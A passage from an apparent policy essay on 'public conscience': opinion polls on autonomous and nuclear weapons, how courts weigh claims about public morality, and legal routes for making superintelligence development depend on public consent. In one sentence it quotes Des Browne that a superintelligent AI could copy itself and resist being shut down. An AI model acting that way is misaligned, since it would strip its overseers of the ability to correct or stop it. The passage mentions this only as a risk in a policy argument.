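Sparrow's point about wording concerns framing effects, which are changes in survey answers caused by a question's wording or context. Carpenter cites work by Sarah Kreps on polls about American drone strikes. Pollsters had worded their questions as if the strikes were legal and effective, which critics disputed. Support fell when Kreps left out those assumptions, and fell further when people could consider civilian casualties.

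Polls about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic have a similar problem. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a survey of 1,976 American adults that Morning Consult conducted for the think tank on 25 February 2026. It found that 53% wanted AI companies to be free to restrict the use of their technology, for example by banning domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, while 29% wanted companies to have to give the military full access. Someone who feared surveillance but had no objection to autonomous weapons would have joined the 53%. About ten days later, Morning Consult polled 2,200 adults for an advocacy group, and Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Three Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026) reported a much larger majority in favor of limits. Opinion need not have changed between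 the two polls, because wanting limits is different from wanting a company to set them.

Some framing effects undermine a survey more than others, however. If people condemn "killer robots" but accept "autonomous defence systems" when both phrases describe the same machine, the poll has measured a reaction to words, and Sparrow's objection is strong. The objection is weak when people change their minds on learning that a weapon would kill fewer civilians, because they are responding to a fact that ought to matter.

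His complaint about ignorance applies to some objections more than others. You don't have to understand chemistry to think it wrong to gas people, and you don't have to understand software to think that a human should make the decision to kill. But the Americans who guessed that an autonomous drone would pick the wrong target more than half the time were relying on a belief about engineering. If that belief is wrong, their opposition is poor evidence of what they would think if they knew the facts.

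Volatility has so far been less of a problem than Sparrow feared. He worried that if opinion changed quickly, nobody could say what the law was at a given moment. Opposition to autonomous weapons was 56% in January 2017 (Amnesty International, 2019), 61% in 2018 and 62% in 2020. Amnesty described opposition as growing, but the surveys covered different sets of countries, so it is safer to conclude that opinion hardly moved. Opponents' reasons were also stable. In both 2018 and 2020, about 66% of opponents said the weapons would "cross a moral line", and just over half worried that they would be unaccountable.

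Those polls came before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which has made armed drones familiar to news audiences. The milder attitudes that Jungherr and colleagues found in 2026 might reflect a real change or just a different question, since Ipsos asked about "lethal autonomous weapons systems in war" and offered a choice between support and opposition. Only repeating the Ipsos question could show which. Sparrow would look for public conscience in the conclusions of open public debate, where people have to give each other reasons, rather than in a count of separate opinions.

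### When a majority approves of killing civilians

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for measuring public conscience with polls. In 2013 Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino published experiments in which Americans considered a strike on a laboratory in Syria. In one version, a nuclear strike was twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy the laboratory, but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. In that version, 39% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike and 52% were willing to approve it.

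*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026) recounts a 2017 study in which Sagan and Valentino found that a majority of Americans would back nuclear strikes that killed two million Iranian civilians if they believed this would save 20,000 American soldiers, a ratio of 100 civilians killed for each soldier saved.

Humanitarian law forbids a massacre even if most people approve of it. If majority approval defined the public conscience, the public conscience would permit the massacre, but the Martens Clause still couldn't authorise it, because the clause applies only where treaties don't cover a case. It can add to people's protection but can't override the rules that protect civilians.

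This answers the legal question but leaves a problem about evidence. Campaigners cite polls when the public condemns a weapon. If they ignore polls when the public approves of one, they seem to know already what conscience requires, and the polls add little. They could plausibly reply that the Americans in these experiments were protecting their own side, so their answers reflect public opinion rather than public conscience. But the same reasoning would also rule out a poll in which people oppose autonomous weapons because they fear being attacked with them.

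A better reply is that these experiments surveyed the wrong people, or at least too narrow a group. The respondents all came from the country that would launch the missile, and nobody consulted Syrians or Iranians. It would also help to know whether respondents thought the strike was morally right or only approved it as the less bad option.

More recent evidence is somewhat more favorable to the public. In January 2023, Allison and colleagues had 1,046 American adults each judge ten pairs of possible strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, the researchers randomly varied the target country, the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths so they could separate the effect of each.

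The number of deaths mattered most to people, but they also ranked the weapons even when deaths and the chance of success were the same. They preferred cyberattacks, followed by conventional weapons and cluster munitions, and then chemical, biological and finally nuclear weapons. When they had to choose between a nuclear strike that was very likely to succeed and a less reliable non-nuclear one, 76% chose the non-nuclear strike.

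This is good evidence that people can object to a type of weapon as well as to its results, as the idea of a public conscience about weapons requires. But it doesn't cancel the earlier findings. China and Russia can retaliate with nuclear weapons, and Syria and Iran could not, so some of the 76% may have answered out of prudence rather than moral objection. The experiment also left out autonomous weapons, so it can't show where they would rank.

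### What a better survey would need

The weaknesses of existing polls suggest how to design one that would come closer to measuring conscience:

- Ask whether using the weapon would be *wrong*, and ask separately whether it would be useful. "Do you support it?" mixes the two.
- Compare the weapon with one that does the same job under human control. Otherwise pacifists will look like opponents of autonomy.
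- Ask people to explain their answers. The coders should apply the same rules to supporters and opponents, without knowing which side a respondent took.
- Measure how strongly people hold their view as a moral one. Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt, in *Attitude Moralization*, note that people vary in how much moral conviction they attach to an attitude.
- Give respondents good arguments on both sides. Keep facts about harm to others, such as civilian deaths, apart from facts about benefits to the respondent's own country.
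- Report the people who don't know, and do not treat them as if they had split evenly.
- Include the populations most likely to be attacked, and decide how to weight countries before seeing the results.
- Repeat the same questions over several years, and publish the results whoever they help.

No survey so far meets all of these conditions. Carpenter asked people for their reasons, but only in one country, and she did not test how firmly they held them. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka compared similar weapons with and without a human pilot, but they asked which drone people preferred. Jungherr and colleagues measured moral objections separately from support in nine countries, but did not ask respondents to give their reasons.

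Taken together, the surveys still support the limited claim that unease about machines that kill without human control is widespread and that, for many people, this unease is moral. They give much less support to the claim that public conscience requires a ban on such machines even if the machines would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Many people seem willing to give up their objection in that case, at least when choosing between two drones in a story.

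A pollster who met every condition on the list would still need someone else to decide how many people must share a judgement before conscience "dictates" it. The Martens Clause uses that word but sets no threshold. If the threshold were 51%, a slightly different sample could change what is forbidden. If it were close to 100%, one large country could prevent any judgement from qualifying. Critics of customary law object to weapon-owning states having much the same power.

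## How do courts test claims about public morality?

Courts outside the law of war have had to decide how much public agreement is enough. American judges look for a moral consensus when they review punishments, trade tribunals let states restrict imports on moral grounds, and the European Court of Human Rights lets states limit some rights to protect morals. All three ask for evidence, but none relies mainly on polls.

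### Counting states in America

The Eighth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments". In 1958 Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that its meaning comes from "the evolving standards of decency that mark the progress of a maturing society". A punishment that Americans accepted in 1791 can therefore become unconstitutional without anyone changing the text.

In 1996 Daryl Atkins and an accomplice robbed and killed an airman in Virginia. A psychologist measured Atkins's IQ at 59, and a jury sentenced him to death. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Constitution forbids executing people with an intellectual disability.

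The majority first looked for a national consensus, and treated laws passed by legislatures as the best evidence of one. In 1989 the Court had found that only two death-penalty states exempted people with an intellectual disability. It thought these were too few to show a consensus, even when added to the 14 states that had no death penalty. By 2002, 18 death-penalty states had an exemption. No state had repealed one, and only five states had executed anyone with a known IQ below 70 since 1989. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for the majority, gave less weight to the number of states than to "the consistency of the direction of change".

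The justices then applied their own judgement. They asked whether such executions served retribution or deterrence, and whether these defendants were more likely to confess falsely or come across badly in court. They found no reason to disagree with the legislatures. The consensus was therefore important evidence but did not settle the case by itself.

Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, thought the consensus was invented. Whether one existed depended heavily on what the justices counted:

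| Method of counting | Share against these executions |
|---|---|
| Death-penalty states with an exemption | 18 of 38 (47%) |
| All states, including those with no death penalty | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Death-penalty states whose exemption also covered older cases | 7 of 38 (18%) |
| Population of death-penalty states, by whether their state had an exemption | 44% |

Scalia used 38 as the denominator because the question arises only in states with the death penalty. A state without it has decided not to execute murderers with an intellectual disability, but it may not consider them less blameworthy than other murderers. His reasoning resembles the nuclear powers' argument that a custom on nuclear weapons could not form over their objection. He mentioned the population figure only to ridicule it, since he wanted a consensus of states and "not a nose count of Americans".

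The majority did not say what percentage of states would make a consensus. Scalia pointed out that in 1989 the Court had let states execute people for murders committed at 16, although 42% of death-penalty states prohibited it. It is hard to see why 47% was enough when 42% was not, unless the trend or the justices' own views made the difference.

He also gave the trend little weight, because no death-penalty state had an exemption 14 years earlier and so the only possible change was towards having one. This is a good point but not a complete answer. States that adopted exemptions could have repealed them, and politicians seldom win votes by being lenient to murderers, so it is significant when many of them are.

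His best argument came from a 1988 opinion by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. By 1972 executions in America had stopped for several years, and a court might have concluded that the public had rejected the death penalty. That would have been a mistake, because states soon brought it back. But if the Court had outlawed capital punishment on that basis, legislatures probably could not have revived it, and the mistake would have become permanent.

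### Rehnquist and the polls

Stevens put the polls in a footnote, together with the views of professional bodies, religious groups and other countries. He wrote that these were "by no means dispositive" but were consistent with the evidence from legislatures.

Chief Justice William Rehnquist objected to using polls. He would have accepted as evidence only the laws that legislatures pass and the sentences that juries give. Voters can remove legislators, and jurors have heard the facts of a particular case. He thought a court should give no weight to a poll that had not persuaded a state's elected representatives to change the law.

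Rehnquist also thought the 27 polls themselves were poor evidence. The pollsters had not disclosed whom they had tried to reach or how they had chosen their samples, and in a few cases they were not identified. Most asked whether people with an intellectual disability should be executed, without allowing for rare cases in which a respondent might think it justified. Rehnquist wanted anyone relying on a survey to introduce it at trial, where the other side could cross-examine its sponsors.

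Rehnquist reprinted the results in an appendix, and they are more one-sided than his criticism suggests. In every poll, a majority of between 56% and about 84% gave the answer less favourable to execution. Three polls let respondents say that execution could be acceptable "depending on the circumstances", and between 24% and 32% did. Most of the other polls found less support than that, so he was right that wording mattered. But in the same three polls, 56% to 65% said that such executions were never right. His complaint about undisclosed samples is harder to answer, although it would be surprising if so many pollsters all made errors large enough to reverse the result.

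FindLaw's *Eighth Amendment Mathematics Part Two* also makes a textual argument for polls. It argues that if judges look at current practice to decide what is "unusual", they should look at current moral feeling to decide what is "cruel", and that polls are one plausible way to learn what that feeling is.

The U.S. Supreme Court cited no polls when it discussed the national consensus in its next major case, *Roper v. Simmons* (2005). Five justices held that states may not execute people for crimes they committed before the age of 18. As in the earlier case, 30 states prohibited the practice. Twelve had no death penalty and 18 exempted juveniles. Only five states had abandoned the juvenile death penalty since 1989, compared with 16 that had exempted people with an intellectual disability between 1989 and 2002. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that the change had been slower because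 more states had rejected juvenile executions to begin with.

### Is the American test still alive?

The test has become less important, though the Court has not overruled it. In *Hall* (2014) and *Moore* (2017), the justices relied heavily on medical opinion when they limited how states could define intellectual disability. Chief Justice John Roberts complained in *Moore* that the majority had looked only to what it considered the medical consensus.

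In *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), Alabama gave the U.S. Supreme Court a chance to go further. The state wanted to execute Joseph Smith, who had scored between 72 and 78 on five IQ tests. According to SCOTUSblog, Alabama attacked the whole "evolving standards" approach in its petition as a "dubious methodology". The justices dismissed the case on 21 May without ruling on it, which left in place the lower courts' decision to spare Smith.

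Justice Clarence Thomas dissented and urged the Court to overrule *Atkins*. He wrote that the Court had stopped using evolving standards to interpret the Eighth Amendment, citing six decisions from 2019 to 2024. No other justice joined his opinion. In a separate dissent, which Thomas joined in full and two other justices joined in part, Justice Samuel Alito argued about how to interpret several IQ scores, not whether *Atkins* was right. So the existing prohibitions remain, but a prisoner who asked today's Court to find a new national consensus would probably struggle.

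### Seals and the public morals exception

The World Trade Organization (WTO) administers rules that restrict how governments treat each other's goods. Its main treaty on trade in goods, the GATT, has a public morals exception that lets a state break those rules when doing so is "necessary to protect public morals".

In 2009 the European Union banned imports and sales of seal products because hunters often kill seals inhumanely. The ban exempted products from Inuit hunts and from hunts that protected fish stocks. *Animal Welfare, Public Morals and Trade* (Howse, Langille and Sykes, 2014) describes Canada and Norway's challenge to the ban.

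An earlier WTO dispute over American restrictions on internet gambling had defined public morals as "standards of right and wrong conduct" maintained by or on behalf of a community or nation. Opinio Juris' *Morality Play at the WTO* (2013) calls this standard "exceedingly easy to satisfy". The words "on behalf of" make it even easier, since a government can maintain a moral standard for its people without asking them.

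The first-level tribunal, known as a panel, asked the parties how a state could prove a public moral and what distinguished one from public opinion. The EU's answer, reproduced in *Evidence of Public Morals* (2013), began with the text of the ban and the record of how the EU had adopted it. The EU argued that elected institutions are best placed to recognise their population's moral concerns, so a law they adopt in good faith should normally count as evidence of those concerns. If doubt remained, a panel could consider:

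- whether the law reflected a religion or a school of moral thought;
- whether it fitted with the state's other moral legislation;
- whether other countries or international organisations treated the subject as a moral one;
- opinion polls, which "may be useful, but are not indispensable".

The first three items suggest that a moral standard usually belongs to a wider set of beliefs and appears in more than one law, whereas an opinion can exist by itself. The EU did not state this distinction directly. It also admitted that authoritarian governments often impose moral rules that their people do not support. The definition covers those rules too, which somewhat weakens the EU's argument.

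In May 2014 the Appellate Body, the WTO's highest tribunal, accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals. The judges rejected Canada's argument that a panel must identify the exact content of the moral standard at issue. Canada also complained that the EU tolerated similar suffering in its own slaughterhouses and in hunts on land. *There's No "Consistency" Requirement for Animal Welfare and Public Morals* (2014) quotes the judges' reply that states may set different levels of protection for similar moral concerns.

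Canada's slaughterhouse argument has some moral force. A public that objects to killing seals but eats factory-farmed pigs may just find seals more appealing. But if a state had to be consistent, it could not prohibit one cruel practice until it was ready to prohibit all of them.

*The Public Morals Exception After Seals* (2014) criticises how little a state now has to prove. A government can apparently write its people's moral concern into a law's text and history without being asked for surveys to confirm it. In *The Public Morals Exception After the WTO Seal Products Dispute*, Serpin reports a worry that the exception could be used to disguise protectionism.

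The seal ban nevertheless failed in part. A state that relies on the exception must also satisfy the article's opening paragraph (the chapeau), which forbids arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries. An Inuit hunter can cause a seal as much pain as a commercial hunter does, and the EU could not explain how the Inuit exemption served its concern for animal welfare. The criteria were also loose enough that commercial hunts might qualify, and the EU had done more to help Inuit in Greenland use the exemption than Inuit in Canada. *WTO Seals* (2014) describes the judges as demanding "gestures of good faith" in how the EU ran the exemption. In 2015 the EU tightened the Inuit exemption and removed a separate one for hunts to protect fish stocks.

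The Appellate Body thus made it easy for governments to show that a moral concern existed and much harder for them to apply it selectively. This is sensible, since judges are better at spotting unequal treatment than at deciding what 500 million Europeans believe. But it doesn't stop a government from inventing a moral concern and applying it evenly.

### Morals and minorities in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict some rights, including free speech and private life, when this is "necessary in a democratic society" to protect morals. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether a restriction meets that test.

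In 1971 English magistrates fined the publisher Richard Handyside for stocking *The Little Red Schoolbook*, a children's guide that included frank advice about sex, and ordered his copies destroyed. The book circulated freely in much of Europe. In *Handyside Case* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of his freedom of expression. It reasoned that Europe had no common concept of morals, so national authorities were better placed to decide what their own societies needed. The leeway this gives them is called the margin of appreciation. Foster's *Fifty years after Handyside* describes the margin in that case as wide.

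The judges relied on the English courts' assessment of the book and its young readers, and did not require evidence of what the British public thought. Judge Hermann Mosler agreed that the book was obscene but doubted that all the measures taken against it were necessary, according to CRIN's *Handyside v the United Kingdom*. The judgment contains a famous defence of ideas that "offend, shock or disturb", but the court still ruled against Handyside.

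The margin was much narrower in *Dudgeon v. United Kingdom* (1981). Northern Ireland still made sex between men a crime, and the police had questioned Jeffrey Dudgeon, a gay man in Belfast, about his private life. Britain argued that the law reflected local morality. A petition against reform had collected nearly 70,000 signatures. A 1978 poll had found people evenly divided on bringing the laws on divorce and homosexuality into line with England's, though it covered both in one question, and someone could easily support one change and oppose the other.

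The judges accepted that many people in Northern Ireland sincerely opposed reform and that this was relevant, but they ruled for Dudgeon by 15 votes to four. They held that shock or offence at what consenting adults do in private could not by itself justify punishing them. They also noted that most other member states no longer treated such acts as crimes.

The judges did not dispute what the public felt, so better polling would not have changed the result. They made the same point more bluntly in *Bayev v. Russia* (2017), about a law against "promoting" homosexuality to minors. Russia defended the law by citing most Russians' disapproval of homosexuality. The judges replied that a minority's rights cannot depend on the majority's acceptance. They distinguished between using popular support to extend rights, which they had sometimes done, and using it to take rights away.

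Majority feeling has sometimes prevailed, however. In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), three women challenged Irish restrictions that had led them to travel to England for abortions. Although most European states allowed abortion more widely, the judges held that Ireland could keep its general ban because the ban reflected the profound moral views of the Irish people. The women had cited polls suggesting that opinion had changed, but the judges thought these too limited to displace the government's account of Irish morals. One of the women won on the narrower ground that Ireland had no proper procedure for deciding whether a pregnancy threatened a woman's life.

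In 2018 about 66% of Irish voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban. The vote shows that courts risk relying on an outdated account of public morality when they trust governments and old referendums over newer polls. It doesn't prove that the judges were wrong in 2010, since opinion may have changed a good deal in those eight years.

The Irish and Northern Irish cases are easier to reconcile if the test is whether an act might harm someone who has not consented. Opponents of abortion believe that it kills a being with a right to life, and the judges left states leeway to decide whether it does. No one could make a similar claim about the consensual sex between men at issue in Dudgeon.

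### The evidence rules compared

| | US punishment | Trade | European human rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose morality counts? | Americans, mainly counted state by state | The community that adopts the measure | The country's public, checked against practice elsewhere in Europe |
| What is its effect? | It limits what a state can do to a prisoner | It excuses a restriction on imports | It may excuse a restriction on a person's rights |
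| What is the main evidence? | State laws and how often states use the punishment | The measure's text and history | National laws, court decisions and referendums |
| How much do polls matter? | Minor support in *Atkins* | Useful but unnecessary, in the EU's view | Too weak to outweigh the government's view in the Irish case |
| What can override it? | The judges' own view of the punishment | A less restrictive alternative, or unjustified discrimination | The rights of the person affected, if the restriction is disproportionate |

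The effect of a moral finding probably matters most. In the American cases, public morality protects an individual from the state, as the Martens Clause protects people from armies. In the trade and European cases, a government cites public morality to defend something it has done to somebody else. A ban on a technology would usually resemble the trade and European cases, because it would stop a developer from building something or a customer from using it. Precedents in which conscience protected the weak therefore give such a ban only limited support.

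### What a test for technology would need

Suppose a government wants to ban software that imitates people's dead relatives because 80% of the public think it is wrong. A court would need several more facts to decide whether public conscience justified the ban.

A test of public conscience would have to define "the public." If only five countries have companies that make the software, and three of them permit it, there is no consensus against it among those five, even if every other country has prohibited it. Scalia would count only those five countries, while Stevens would count all countries. The test should specify in advance which countries count, because otherwise each side will choose the group that suits it.

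The judgement must also be specific enough to become a rule. People who condemn the software in general may accept it for a widow who wants to hear her husband's voice, just as Rehnquist suspected that people who opposed executing a whole group might make exceptions. Legislatures have to write those exceptions down, which is one reason laws are better evidence than polls. But often no laws yet cover a new technology, so a court that accepted only legislation would have nothing to count. It would have to give polls and other direct evidence more weight than these courts have, and the sponsors of that evidence should have to disclose their methods and answer questions about them.

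A legal test must also assign the burden of proof. The WTO requires little evidence from a government about its people's morals, but then checks whether the government applies them fairly. If a test for technology copied only the lenient evidence requirement, a government could ban almost anything by claiming a moral purpose. A court should be suspicious, for example, if a ban exempted a local company whose software did the same thing.

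*Dudgeon* suggests that other people's disgust is not enough to stop the widow from using the software in private. The government would have a better case if it could show harm to people who had not agreed to take part, such as children who could not tell the imitation from a living parent. The same distinction applies to frontier AI, between objections to what a willing user does with a model and objections to a danger that a developer imposes on everyone.

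Finally, courts need a way to correct mistakes in applying the test. Public feeling about a new technology can change quickly once people have used it, and O'Connor's warning about 1972 also applies here. If a court misread the public, a ban would do less damage if it expired after five years unless the legislature renewed it. An expiry date would not help if a court wrongly found no public objection and the technology did irreversible harm.

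## Could public conscience legally limit civilian frontier AI?

Public conscience cannot limit civilian AI through the Martens Clause, because it applies only in armed conflict. A government that wanted AI development to depend on public agreement would have to write that condition into a new treaty or statute. Campaigners have called for this since 2025, but most bills and draft treaties still leave the decision to governments and experts.

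### What the Martens Clause can reach

Humanitarian law mainly restrains states and armed groups that are fighting each other, not companies training chatbots in peacetime. Even if a company lost control of an AI system and it killed a million people, the Martens Clause would not apply, because there would be no armed conflict.

The clause becomes relevant once an army builds a civilian model into a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires member states to check whether a new weapon would break international law, and the ICRC advises them to consider public conscience when they do. Suppose an army buys a commercial language model to pick targets for its drones. Its lawyers would have to review the targeting system, and public unease about machines that kill could count against it. But the lawyers would not review whether the company should have trained the model, or what its civilian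 customers do with it. Each army also reviews its own weapons and doesn't have to publish the result.

Supporters of limits could still argue for extending the clause by analogy. The clause stops armies from treating a gap in the treaties as permission, and the gaps in AI law are much larger. The danger may be comparable too. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, likens superintelligence to nuclear war in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, and adds that a bomb cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down.

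This is a good reason to write a new law, but it gives little reason to think that one already exists. States have accepted the Martens Clause for war, but never for commerce. A civilian version would also let governments restrain their own citizens, who may normally do whatever the law does not forbid, a freedom that protects them from officials who invent offences after the event. The analogy does suggest that legislators should not assume people accept a technology just because no law prohibits it.

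### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a consent condition is the *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will keep it safe and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute counts 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition. Among the signatories are the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser.

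The second condition would matter even if scientists solved the safety problem and agreed that a superintelligence would always obey its owners. People could still refuse it because it would leave most of them without work, or because they thought it degrading to have machines direct their lives. The Statement's introductory note lists such concerns, including economic obsolescence and losses of freedom and dignity. Yet some supporters describe the proposal as if it had only one condition. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls it "simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures".

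"Buy-in" is also broader than public conscience. Someone may withhold it because they think superintelligence is wrong, or only because they fear for their own job. It is vaguer than consent too, because it could refer to a mood that a pollster detects rather than permission that somebody gives. Browne, who signed the Statement, remembers the condition as "widespread public consent".

Anyone who turned the condition into law would first have to decide whose agreement counts. The institute launched the Statement alongside a poll of Americans, but an uncontrollable superintelligence would endanger people in other countries just as much.

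They would also have to decide what "strong" means. Suppose five countries with equal numbers of voters hold a vote on lifting the prohibition, and support is 70%, 65%, 62%, 55% and 45%. Overall support is 59.4%. A simple majority rule would lift the prohibition, but a 60% rule would keep it, and so would a rule requiring a majority in every country.

People's answers would also depend on the wording of the question. One person could reasonably answer no to "Should companies build superintelligence?" and yes to "Should this company train this model, which most safety researchers consider controllable?" If officials asked before scientists had reached a consensus, people would have to guess about safety. Asking afterwards would let people concentrate on their other objections, but a single yes might also authorise every more powerful successor.

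Finally, somebody would have to certify the answer. A court, a parliament or a UN body could do it, but the Statement names none of them. It also doesn't say whether the public may change its mind. Even if the public may, a government that can take a medicine off the market may be unable to withdraw a superintelligence that is already running.

Companies would have a strong incentive to manufacture public support. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, recalls hearing people there say "We need to sell the public on AGI", because otherwise the public would not let them build it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with roughly human ability in all areas. His recollection appears in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, a roundup of the debate by the blogger thezvi.

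Supporters reply that the Statement is not a draft law. Its stated purpose is to publicise that many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, points out that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". This is a fair defence of a campaign slogan, but legislators eventually had to choose an age, and those who adopt the Statement would similarly have to specify what it leaves undefined.

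### Four legal routes

Public agreement could become a legal condition in several ways, which give the decision to different people.

| Route | Who decides | What triggers the limit | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Governments | Enough states ratify it | An amendment, or a decision by the treaty's council |
| Statute or licence | A legislature, then a regulator | A developer reaches a set size or capability | Repeal, or approval of a particular model |
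| Referendum | Voters | A law requires a vote before development | A yes vote by the required majority |
| Trade restriction | The importing country's government | Someone tries to sell a prohibited product there | Repeal, or pressure after a trading partner wins a legal challenge |

#### Treaty

The most detailed draft treaties come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI. One of them, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It would require states to prohibit any training run above 10²⁴ computing operations. This limit would also stop much ordinary AI development, since the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations.

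A council of 15 states would run the system. Five seats would always belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the other ten would carry two-year terms. If the treaty's director-general proposed a higher training limit, a majority of the council members present could approve it. Because ten members make a quorum, as few as six states could decide. Lifting the ban on superintelligence would take an amendment, which any member state could block. The treaty has no expiry date, and none of its articles mentions public consent. A single government could therefore keep the ban in place even if scientists and most of the world's people wanted to end it.

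The draft also lets member states sabotage or bomb data centres, including those in countries that never joined, to stop superintelligence. Humanitarian law, including the Martens Clause, would apply to such an attack. Under the draft, attackers should minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which sounds weaker than the existing law of war. Public conscience might therefore have a firmer legal role in limiting how a ban is enforced than in justifying the ban.

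*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal from MIRI's governance team, would start with an executive council of just the United States and China, which could admit other powerful states later. In their 2026 version, Scher and colleagues quote the Statement and offer their agreement as one form such a prohibition could take. They would end the halt when developers could proceed without catastrophic risk, which might take decades. This requirement resembles the Statement's first condition, but they don't include the second. They want few parties to have a say in changes so that the agreement can adapt quickly, and a worldwide consultation would slow it down.

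A treaty could give the public a say without a world vote. States might agree that each parliament must approve any decision to lift the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft provides for a review conference every three years, which would be a natural occasion for such a decision. For now, the larger obstacle is that the United States is unlikely to join. In September 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he opposed any "globalist scheme to control" AI.

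#### Statute or licence

In March 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which quotes the Statement in its findings. The bill would stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed laws on product safety, jobs, energy and other matters, and expressly ended the moratorium. One of those laws would have to let affected communities approve or reject each new data centre.

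This is the clearest consent condition in any of these drafts, but it gives a vote only to people who live near the data centre. They might reject a harmless data centre because of the noise, or accept one that a company will use to train a model that endangers people elsewhere too.

A later bill by Sanders and Representative Greg Casar deals directly with superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the 3 September announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes him as saying that Americans and "people throughout the world must determine that future". But their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban, a new federal agency and a board of expert advisers, with no public vote. Developers of other advanced AI would have to wait for the agency's rules. They would then have to submit plans before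 development and get approval before release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

A permanent statute lasts only until a later Congress repeals it, so voters would still have indirect control. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

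The bill also defines superintelligence much more broadly than the Statement does, including any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its Astra model, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The ban could arguably cover a product that people were already using. Someone who agreed that nobody should build an uncontrollable machine would not necessarily support banning such a product.

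Tegmark thinks a law wouldn't need to define superintelligence. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate published by Shapira, he proposed a licensing agency modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration. Developers would have to show that their systems were safe enough, and independent experts would decide whether the benefits outweighed the harms. This would be easier to administer than the Statement, partly because the public would have no separate power to refuse a model the experts had approved.

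His opponent, Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, predicted that established industries would use such an agency to block useful technology, for instance by demanding that no model cause job losses. He had some reason to worry, because under the data centre bill Congress could not end the moratorium without first passing policies "to prevent job displacement". A defender of public consent could answer that workers are members of the public and may object to losing their jobs. Their interest would be legitimate but distinct from a shared moral judgement, and a licensing law would have to specify whether both count.

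Another U.S. Senate bill, from 2025, would leave the matter to officials. It would have a federal testing programme develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.

Any purely national condition also has limited reach. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Browne wants Britain to prohibit superintelligence domestically first and then build a coalition. This makes more sense as a way to start negotiations than as protection in itself.

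#### Referendum

Prohibitions that only the public can lift are unusual, but Ireland had one. Irish voters put a ban on abortion into their constitution in 1983 and removed it in another referendum in 2018. Irish law specified what the Statement leaves open. The public was the Irish electorate, the threshold was a simple majority of votes, the question was a specific constitutional amendment, and a returning officer certified the result. But many women travelled to England for abortions while the ban was in force, and AI developers could likewise move abroad.

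Voters have decided before whether a technology could be used. In 1978, Austrians voted on whether to start up a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. About 50.5% voted no, and it never opened. If the law had required strong support, the station would have stayed closed even after a narrow yes vote.

There is a reasonable case for setting a high threshold for permission, because voters can reconsider a refusal of superintelligence in five years but may be unable to reverse an approval. However, waiting also causes irreversible harm, such as the deaths of patients whom a medical breakthrough might have saved. And if permission requires two-thirds of the vote, just over a third of voters can block it for everyone.

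Voters in a referendum could decide whether to allow superintelligence in principle and leave a regulator to judge each system, much as some American towns vote to exceed a tax limit and let officials set the budget. This would keep the Statement's two conditions separate. However, the United States, which has the leading developers, could not easily use this approach because it has no procedure for a national referendum. No institution could organise a global one either.

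#### Trade restriction

A country without its own AI developers could keep out superintelligent systems by banning their sale, and it could defend the ban under the WTO's public morals exception. The WTO's treaty on services, which probably covers online models, has its own version of the exception. The government would decide what the public's morals were and could do so without consulting the public.

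A sales ban can address objections to how people use a product, but it does little about the danger of an uncontrollable system, which could cross a border without anyone buying it. A government could go further and reject every product from a company developing superintelligence anywhere, just as the European Union restricted seal products because of how hunters killed the animals. Such a ban might influence a developer if the market were large. But the government would have to treat its own companies the same way, or the ban could fail as unjustified discrimination.

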